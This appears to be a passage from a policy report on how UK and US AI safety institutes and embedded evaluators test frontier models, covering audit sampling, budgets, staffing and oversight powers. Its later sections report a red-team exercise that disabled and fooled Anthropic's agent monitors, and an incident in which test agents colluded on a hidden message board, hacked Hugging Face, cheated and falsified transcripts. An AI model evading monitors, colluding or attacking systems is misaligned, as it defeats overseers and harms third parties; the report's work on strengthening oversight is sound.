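An institute can reduce the risk of missing something by fully assessing some updates that pass the short test. It would choose them at random and tell the developer only after it had received the final version. If it fully assessed one update in ten, the chance of at least one full assessment in eight updates would be 57 per cent, rising to 83 per cent if it assessed one in five. An ability that appeared unnoticed in one update would usually still be there in the next, so a later assessment could find it.

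If the institute reserved some tasks for these audits, a developer would gain less from tuning its updates to the short test.

The audits would also help measure how often the short test misses important changes. Suppose the institute fully assesses 20 updates that passed the test and finds no important change in any of them. It could then conclude with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 14 per cent of passing updates contain an important change. But if it audits only one update in ten, it would need 200 updates to complete 20 audits. It could get an answer sooner by auditing more often at first or by combining results from several companies, although the test may not work equally well for every company's models.

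Random audits would have been little help with the GPT-4o update. If the institute had been auditing one update in ten, it would have had a 90 per cent chance of skipping this one, and OpenAI withdrew the update before a full assessment could have finished. Users noticed the flattery within days and complained publicly. For changes that are obvious to ordinary users, monitoring complaints after release is faster and cheaper than any audit. Random audits are more useful for dangerous abilities that few users would try out and that those few might not report.

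## How many releases an institute can cover

Difference checks and random audits take less time than full assessments, but they still need staff. The number of releases an institute can cover depends mainly on its budget and on how many specialists will accept government pay.

### Budgets and staff

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66m per financial year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), its parent department's annual report. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120m but did not specify the period. Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent.

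The American institute, CAISI, has much less. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July that Congress gave it $10m in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. That was less than a fifth of the $55m that NIST received for AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urged House appropriators to fund the work fully. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget for that year at $15m because it also counts half of a two-year $10m loan from a government technology fund.

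NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work but gives no separate figure for CAISI. IFP's cost model allows a rough estimate. It assumes about $350,000 a year per person, adds 10 per cent for overheads, and then adds 18 per cent of that total for contracts, grants and computing, which brings the cost to about $454,000 per person. NIST's own request for $16m and 34 new positions is close to this, since $16m would pay for 35 people at that cost.

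| Annual funding for CAISI | Origin of the figure | People it would pay for at IFP's prices |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15m | The same, with the loan | 33 |
| $20m | House bill that would give CAISI a basis in law | 44 |
| $27m | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84m | IFP's estimate for all the tasks the administration has given CAISI | 185 |
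| $100m | The bill's sponsor, on what CAISI will eventually need | 220 |

The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment to write the $100m into the bill but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the administration's request slightly higher, at $28m, and reported in June that Congress was still working on the budget. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) still gave the institute's allocation as $10m a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

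A larger budget would not remove the limits on pay. Most of the scientists in NIST's request would earn $143,913 or $169,279 a year. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty". These temporary posts may be the only realistic way to hire some of them, but they are a poor fit for continuous work because a tester who has spent a year learning one developer's safeguards is hard to replace.

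Both institutes have also been through upheaval. CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. If the institute had between 22 and 33 people, those three were roughly a tenth of its staff. In Britain, a new government disbanded UK AISI's parent department in the summer. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that the reorganisation would take 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly.

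### Tests completed and models covered

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If it did them all after its first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems in its first two years. The evaluation and system totals aren't comparable, because one model can have several evaluations.

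CAISI has published only a fraction of this work. NIST's target for fiscal 2027 was four published reports on frontier models with the existing budget, or eight with the extra $16m. By 2029 the targets would be five with the existing budget and 12 with the extra money. Eight reports would be about a third of the 24 or so evaluations that CAISI seems to complete in a year. By August 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its results, and members of Congress were asking why.

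The table lists eight of the most prominent OpenAI and Anthropic releases between April and November 2026, with the public information about government tests of each.

| Release | Published findings from a government institute |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI's own report on cyber abilities |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | UK AISI's findings in Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI's findings in Anthropic's system card |
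| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | None reported by Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI's own report on cyber abilities |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison results in UK AISI's report on the Astra models |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI's own reports on unsanctioned attacks and on the Zero Energy range |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI's own report on the Zero Energy range |

Seven of the eight models have some published finding, and UK AISI wrote its own reports on four. Coverage of the two companies' strongest models is good but narrow, because most of the findings concern hacking. A published result on hacking is much less than the full assessments of 2024, which also covered biology and software development.

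The wider market has had less attention. No title in UK AISI's list of publications from December 2025 to October 2026 names a Google model, although The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in Gemini. The table also leaves out smaller models and other versions, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders cannot calculate an overall coverage rate because the institutes keep many results private and developers sometimes change a model without renaming it.

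### A year's work for 30 testers

Suppose an institute has 30 testers who each work 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, giving it 1,320 person-weeks. Suppose also that it has agreements with five developers, as CAISI does, and that each developer brings out three generations of models a year, with four versions in each. The institute would then have 60 releases to cover each year.

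If a full assessment takes 60 person-weeks, testing every release fully would take 3,600, or about 82 testers. Suppose the institute instead picks 12 releases for full assessment and gives the other 48 a difference check. With *N* releases, *n* full assessments, and costs of *F* for a full assessment and *D* for a check, the total is

*W* = *nF* + (*N* − *n*)*D*

If each check takes 6 person-weeks, the total is 12 × 60 + 48 × 6 = 1,008 person-weeks. The remaining 312 person-weeks would be enough for seven people to do continuous red-teaming all year.

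| Plan for 60 releases | Person-weeks needed | Left from 1,320 |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment of every release | 3,600 | Short by 2,280 |
| 12 full assessments, 48 checks at 6 person-weeks | 1,008 | 312 |
| The same, with checks at 12 person-weeks | 1,296 | 24 |
| Checks at 6, with 5 of them leading to full assessments | 1,308 | 12 |
| Checks at 6, with 19 of them leading to full assessments | 2,148 | Short by 828 |

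If each check takes twice as much staff time, the number of people available for red-teaming falls from seven to about half of one. If each check takes more than 12.5 person-weeks, the institute could not finish the plan.

False alarms matter just as much. At the rate of one in ten calculated earlier for a comparison in a single field, 48 checks would lead to about five unnecessary full assessments, which would use up nearly all the spare time. If each check covered five fields, about 19 of the 48 would set off at least one false alarm, and the plan would fail. After an alarm, the institute could first repeat the comparison with more tasks, which would take much less work than a full assessment.

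Random audits would use the same spare time. Fully assessing one in ten of the updates that passed their check would take up to 300 person-weeks, so an institute with these resources would have time for either the audits or the continuous red-teaming, but not both.

The staff time needed for a full assessment is the least certain figure in the calculation. Neither institute's published totals give staff time per model, but they can be used to estimate an upper limit on the average. At IFP's prices and staffing ratios, CAISI's $15m would have paid for about 30 technical staff, who would have had about 2,200 person-weeks over the 20 months from August 2024. That is 55 person-weeks for each of the 40 evaluations if staff did nothing else. Since CAISI also works on standards and research, and some of the 40 were probably brief, the average is a poor guide to the staff time needed for the longest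 assessments.

The upper limit for UK AISI is higher, at about 190 person-weeks per system. This assumes it averaged 65 technical staff over its first two years of testing, which gives 5,720 person-weeks for 30 systems. The real figure must be much lower, because much of that time went on research into persuasion, methods for controlling AI systems and other subjects. But if a full assessment did take 190 person-weeks, the 12 full assessments would take 2,280, and 30 testers could complete only five of them along with the 48 checks.

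UK AISI has over 100 technical staff. If each worked 44 weeks a year, they could in principle assess all 60 releases at 60 person-weeks each and have 800 person-weeks left over. But they would have to give up all their other research, including work on new tests.

An annual total also doesn't show busy periods. An institute needs about 15 people working at once to complete a 60 person-week assessment in the 30 days before a release. A team of 30 can therefore handle two launches in the same month but not three. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

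### Access without testers

Standing access helps with those busy periods, though it doesn't give an institute's staff more working hours. If they can still use a model after launch, they can test for the most dangerous abilities first and leave the rest for a quieter month.

Standing access can even make the shortage worse, because testers can keep trying to break fixes and investigating odd results long after a launch. This work is useful, but it takes time away from testing the next release.

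Deep work with one developer takes people away from the others. If five testers spend 17 weeks, about the length of UK AISI's 2025 collaboration with OpenAI, on one company's biological safeguards, they use 85 person-weeks. That is enough for 14 difference checks, or for one full assessment with some time to spare.

Depth was probably the better choice in that case, since one repair to the shared monitors could protect both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Fourteen quick checks might have found a sudden jump in capability in another company's model, but they probably wouldn't have led any company to repair its safeguards. The case for quick checks is stronger if a smaller developer with weak safeguards has had no attention for a year, which could easily happen if an institute follows only its most cooperative partners.

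Testers also have to build and maintain their tests. Zero Energy took five months, and the illustration has no separate allowance for such work. It also doesn't allow for unexpected work, such as in the autumn of 2026, when UK AISI had to investigate the unsanctioned behaviour of its own test agents and change the security of its test environment.

### Ways to stretch the staff

Automation is the most obvious way to save time. Software can give a model hundreds of questions or hacking puzzles and score the answers, and it can also run and score many agent tasks. Running existing tests can be cheap. Ten successful runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's median cost come to a little over half the cost of one person-week, using IFP's figure of $350,000 a year. Some tests need far more computing, and UK AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's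 *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

IFP expects test suites to "run for many years before needing major updates", which would let CAISI move its engineers to other work once they had built the first set. That looks optimistic, at least for hacking, because UK AISI saw models beat both The Last Ones test and the much harder Zero Energy test within 2026. If an institute moved its test builders elsewhere, every new model would soon pass its tests.

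People still have to interpret the results. IFP notes that evaluators may need to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. UK AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide which parts to read closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. It speeds up the reading but doesn't replace it. Of the methods UK AISI lists, the hardest to automate are red-teaming by subject experts and studies of how much a model helps real people with a task.

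AI agents could take over some of the skilled work too. When The New York Times visited, four UK AISI experts were using an algorithm that sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave a forbidden answer. In July the institute also used frontier models to search its own research platform for security mistakes. Both examples show AI increasing what a few specialists can do, but there is no measurement of the hours saved in either case. Agents also need supervision, which takes time, because they cheat in tests and have attacked real targets without permission. And if an institute used one company's model to test that company's next model, it would have to check that the tester was not overlooking faults the two had in common.

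The staff time saved depends on which tasks the agents take over. In the illustration, halving the time spent on difference checks would free 144 person-weeks, while halving the time spent on full assessments would free 360. But the difference checks are easier to automate because they repeat a fixed set of tasks.

Choosing models by risk saves more than either. It cuts the number of full assessments from 60 to 12, which makes the plan feasible. IFP also proposes that CAISI concentrate on threats to national security and spend little effort on general ability, which companies already measure well. UK AISI's research offers another reason to start with the strongest closed models. In July 2026 it found that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A full test of a leading closed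 model therefore gives some warning of what will soon be freely available. That warning is getting shorter, since the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

This approach is risky because someone has to rank the models before testing them, and a cheap or specialised model may get a low rank and still be dangerous in one field. Running a few tests on every model, as in the 48 checks, gives some protection against that mistake.

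### Sharing the work

If two institutes with 30 testers each split the 60 releases evenly, each would need 504 person-weeks instead of 1,008. They would have to trust each other's results, and they would save nothing if both tested every important model. The British and American institutes have already shared some work. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

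Britain has also looked for other partners. It signed an agreement in May with Australia's new institute, and the UK government said at the time that UK AISI shares best practice with research bodies across the world's major economies. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports plans to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada. These arrangements mostly concern methods. Sharing methods makes it easier for one country to rely on another's results, but it doesn't give the other country a model to test. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, so no other institute outside the United States could have shared the testing.

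Closed models are therefore harder to divide between countries. A newer institute could start with open-weight models, leaving Britain and the United States more time for the models that only they can access. Governments may still want their own specialists to handle some questions, especially those involving secret information about weapons.

Agencies within one government can share work more easily. NIST reports that evaluators from across the American government may join CAISI's tests, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. IFP expects CAISI to develop its biological, chemical and nuclear tests with departments that already have the expertise, such as Energy and Homeland Security. This would give CAISI skills it could not afford to hire, though these experts also have other jobs.

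Secondments can fill staffing gaps faster than recruitment. American law lets CAISI borrow people from outside the federal government, and other agencies can lend staff without charge. IFP calls these measures "piecemeal" and doubts that they could support even its $26m version of CAISI. A secondee from an AI company would bring up-to-date knowledge but could not fairly test that company's models, and might have trouble testing a rival's. UK AISI has faced similar conflicts of interest among its leaders. Its co-founder and chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining.

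Private evaluators could add more people than any of these arrangements. Trajectory Labs and Irregular already test models for developers, and other companies can build tests for governments to use. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A ready-made benchmark saves the institute months of writing its own, but its staff still have to run the benchmark and judge the results.

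The main objection to private testing is that the developer usually chooses and pays the tester, who then has a reason not to upset the client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they depend less on the companies they assess. An institute could then leave most of the difference checks to accredited firms and repeat a few itself. In the illustration, handing over all 48 checks would free 288 person-weeks. Repeating five would use 30 of those, and the institute would also need time to brief the firms and read their reports.

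### The developer's staff time

Every test also takes up the time of the company's engineers, who have to prepare the access, answer questions and fix whatever the testers find. None of the developers has published the hours, so these figures are again only an illustration. Suppose a full assessment takes 10 person-weeks of a developer's time and a difference check takes one. A company with 12 of the 60 releases, two of them fully assessed, would spend 30 person-weeks a year on one institute, less than one full-time employee's work.

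If four governments each asked for the same tests, the work would take 120 person-weeks, or nearly three full-time employees. Those employees would be hard to replace, because testers' questions go to the few people who understand a particular filter or training run, often while they are trying to finish the product. Fixing the problems that testers find could take far longer than the testing. For example, if several engineers worked for a month or two on Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, that alone would exceed an allowance of 10 person-weeks.

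A developer therefore has good reason to prefer one thorough assessment that several governments accept. It also benefits if the institute has enough staff to reply quickly, since a slow reply can delay a launch. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

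## Evaluators working inside the companies

An institute with standing access usually works from outside the company, through an API. Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices, with access similar to an employee's. If they stay permanently, this is the most continuous form of access yet proposed for frontier AI. So far, embedded evaluators have come from independent organisations, not governments.

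Working inside the company matters most for models the public never sees. Developers use their strongest models in-house to write code, run experiments and train other models, often long before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks, such as a model that tampers with its successor. It also argues that much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't judge by questioning a model.

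### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR, the non-profit that had tested GPT-5 before release, carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent and trying to get past part of the software that monitors the company's agents for serious misbehaviour.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes an evaluator who, with only modest effort, disabled some of Anthropic's monitors, fooled others, and found that some agents' activity was escaping monitoring altogether. METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester using an API would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another flaw within 24 hours.

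Current models would find it much harder to evade the monitors than the evaluator did, because the monitors can read the models' planning but could not see the evaluator's notes and brainstorming. METR believes that monitors with access to these would have caught the evaluator almost immediately. This protection depends on models continuing to plan in text that monitors can read.

METR had time to examine only part of Anthropic's monitoring system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) points out that METR's account of the exercise doesn't mention any check on what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether a person looks at it in time to prevent harm. METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up, so Anthropic could have changed its monitoring a month later without METR knowing.

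### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those then joined an attack that compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attacking agents seem to have targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

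OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model chiefly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Neither a one-off pre-release test nor continuous access to the versions customers get would have covered it. Anthropic disclosed three similar cases, in which models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, and the press reported one at Meta in August.

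OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days on the premises at the end of July. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so the company invited them back for two days in early August. They returned for another two days in mid-August, when OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts. The evaluators also corrected mistakes during these visits. For example, they learned only on the third visit that a word in the agents' messages, which they had taken to mean a phase of a project, was an agent's name.

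The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Charnock and colleagues also count 1.2 million message board entries. METR counts more than 70,000 messages and files, so the larger figure presumably includes other records from the board. Three people reading every transcript in six days would each have had to finish about 72 a day, and the transcripts were extremely long. The evaluators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in API credits, more than the $350,000 a year that IFP allows for one CAISI employee. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no payment.

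The evidence had several weaknesses:

- The AI agents that did much of the analysis were often unreliable.
- The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.
- A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.
- The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

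OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation, which left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned repairs. METR's report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but it can't confirm that OpenAI has fixed the causes.

### Seven choices for a lasting arrangement

Both pilots were narrow and short. In their September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues set out the choices a developer and its evaluators would have to make to establish a lasting arrangement.

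| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
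| Terms | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Settle all four before the work begins |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | None, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | A senior employee first, then the board; the government as a later addition |

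Alignment here means that a model does what its developers intend, without deceiving them or cheating. Evaluators need to check for it during training because the final version may not show behaviour that was visible earlier. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, for example, the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent.

The three kinds of information are useful partly because evaluators can check each against the others. An engineer may tell them that a team ignores half its alarms, which isn't recorded in any document, and they can test the live system to see whether the engineer is right. But employees may say less when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't see.

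The terms should protect evaluators from being sued for honest testing within the agreed scope. Developers face legal risks too, because a court can order an evaluator to hand over its records. For instance, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for inspection could therefore create evidence against itself, a risk its rivals can avoid by refusing.

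The paper recommends letting developers redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely make them look bad. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Escalation was the least developed part of the Anthropic pilot. METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix a flaw.

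### Continuous or periodic review

Charnock and colleagues favour a permanent presence mainly because developers keep changing their internal systems. A company may give its agents new tools or rewrite a monitor soon after the evaluators leave. Evaluators who stay can examine these changes as they happen and check that repairs still work months later. They also don't have to renegotiate access and relearn the systems for each review.

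If evaluators instead came for three weeks every quarter, an incident lasting five days, about as long as the one at OpenAI, would have only a 29 per cent chance of overlapping with a visit. Evaluators who were present might still miss it, since OpenAI's own staff and monitors failed to prevent the attack. A permanent team would probably have helped more by testing the agents' isolation beforehand.

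The paper concedes that periodic review is reasonable where a company's systems change slowly and occasional visits give similar assurance, though it expects such cases to be uncommon. It also accepts periodic reviews as a temporary measure when evaluators are scarce or nobody has yet tried assessing a particular area. These reviews should last as long as the work requires, with further visits after serious incidents. A fixed schedule makes results easier to compare over time but gives the company time to prepare. Unannounced visits would reduce that problem but cause more disruption.

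The shortage of evaluators may persist. Two resident evaluators at each of five developers would use 440 person-weeks a year, but the hypothetical institute with 30 testers had only 312 to spare.

### What the companies promised and what followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

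Anthropic began with the consultancy Accenture, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published that October, reports that a METR team had started work with employee-like access, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. If Accenture and Anthropic are also investing in a shared business, their partnership meets that condition only in a narrow sense.

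Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. METR published its first results on 5 November, after studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and reviewing the section on this subject in the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

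Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's wider assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might well reach a different conclusion, but no outside expert can see that evidence.

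OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it published principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations.

| Organisation | Scale | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
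| Transluce | On-site team for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitors |
| Goodfire | Embedded researchers who study models' internal workings | Faults and alignment problems during training |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes giving assessors access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires. That is far more than the institutes had in their 2024 tests. But the assessors have to stay within an agreed scope, while an employee can usually check a related system when a question leads there. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell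 far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed with those researchers. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of a problem that employees know about but nobody has documented. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo calls this right to describe the limits of its work essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

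By early December, Anthropic had a team with no announced end date, and OpenAI had a set of pilots. Neither company had given evaluators any power over its decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on those decisions.

### What nuclear and bank inspectors can compel

Amodei compared the proposal to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Charnock and colleagues cite the same precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, keeps examiners permanently based at those with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

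These inspectors do much the same daily work that embedded AI evaluators would do, but they have legal authority. Federal rules require a nuclear plant to give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to its regular employees', whereas an AI company chooses which evaluators to invite and grants them employee-like access by contract. Bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath, while METR can request interviews with OpenAI's engineers. In the Hugging Face case, METR did not have direct access to the infrastructure data.

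Inspectors also report to agencies that can act on what they find. The NRC can fine a plant's owner or suspend its licence, and the banking regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. An embedded AI evaluator can complain to the company's management or board and, if the contract allows, publish the complaint.

American law forbids slaughtering animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so a slaughterhouse that shuts out its inspector has to stop work. By contrast, an AI company that ended its agreement with METR could keep training models. Its reputation might suffer, particularly after such public promises, but that depends on how much customers, investors and governments care.

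### Closeness and independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

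Permanent access could add to this problem. Evaluators who share an office with engineers for a year may come to like them, accept their assumptions, or hope for a job at the company. They also know that they could lose their access if they write a hostile report.

Government inspectors with legal authority have had similar trouble, partly because of problems in their own agencies. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest banks. He concluded that it had become too deferential to them and that its examiners feared contradicting their own superiors. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at the plant. The NRC's inspector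 general later found that the agency had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection largely to spare its owner the cost. Staff at NRC headquarters made that decision, so friendships at the plant can't explain it.

Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators between companies, as the nuclear industry requires for resident inspectors. Rotation weakens personal ties, but each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, and few people are qualified. Where rotation isn't practical, the paper suggests that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings. These reviewers would be less attached to the developer's engineers, but they would still share their organisation's social ties and its interest in being invited back. A reviewer from a different organisation would be a stronger check, if the developer agreed to show that reviewer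 the same evidence.

The evidence so far is strongest for editorial control. METR used its control to disagree publicly with Anthropic about the warning threshold and to reveal how much evidence the company had redacted. An evaluator captured by the company would probably have done neither. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic on the larger question, that the risk was low, and the disagreement did the company little harm.

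METR's report on the Hugging Face incident shows a subtler pressure. METR acknowledges it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced its judgements in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI made no payment or threat. The pressure arose because METR cannot do its work without companies' cooperation.

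Government institutes with standing access depend on the same cooperation from developers. Their testers were in frequent contact with both companies' staff in 2025, and could earn far more at either company. They mostly work remotely, so they may form weaker friendships with company staff than embedded evaluators. But losing a major developer's cooperation would hurt an institute at least as much as it would hurt METR. The American institute also faces pressure from the White House, to which some of its senior staff now report.

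The remedies would also work differently for the institutes. CAISI would find it hard to move its few specialists between companies, but the British and American institutes could review each other's findings. They have been weaker than METR on editorial control. When they briefly confirmed the 2025 collaborations, they didn't say what they had left out or whether they disagreed with anything. An institute could copy METR's practice without new access or staff by stating in each report what it could not examine, what the company had removed, and whether the missing material affected its conclusions.

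Governments could also place their own staff inside the companies. Those staff could examine classified weapons information, which METR can't see. A law could give them the powers of a bank examiner. Without such a law, they would need the company's permission to enter the building, just as METR does. But engineers might be less candid with an official whose notes could lead to a fine.

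## The United States in 2026: standing agreements and a 30-day window

No federal law gave American officials a general right to test unreleased AI models in 2026, so they relied on two voluntary arrangements. CAISI had agreements with five developers that covered models before and after release. Executive Order 14409 added a framework that let officials examine the models most capable of hacking for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company received them.

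### CAISI's agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those two partnerships were "ongoing".

The agreements let CAISI test models before release and after deployment, including in classified settings and often with reduced safeguards. According to NIST, specialists from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes.

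This is standing access, at least formally, because CAISI's permission to test does not end at launch. But *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer must announce each update, whether testers' accounts stay open between evaluations, or how easily either side can end the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 memoranda also made no provision for publishing test results.

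### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for access. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had only a consulting role.

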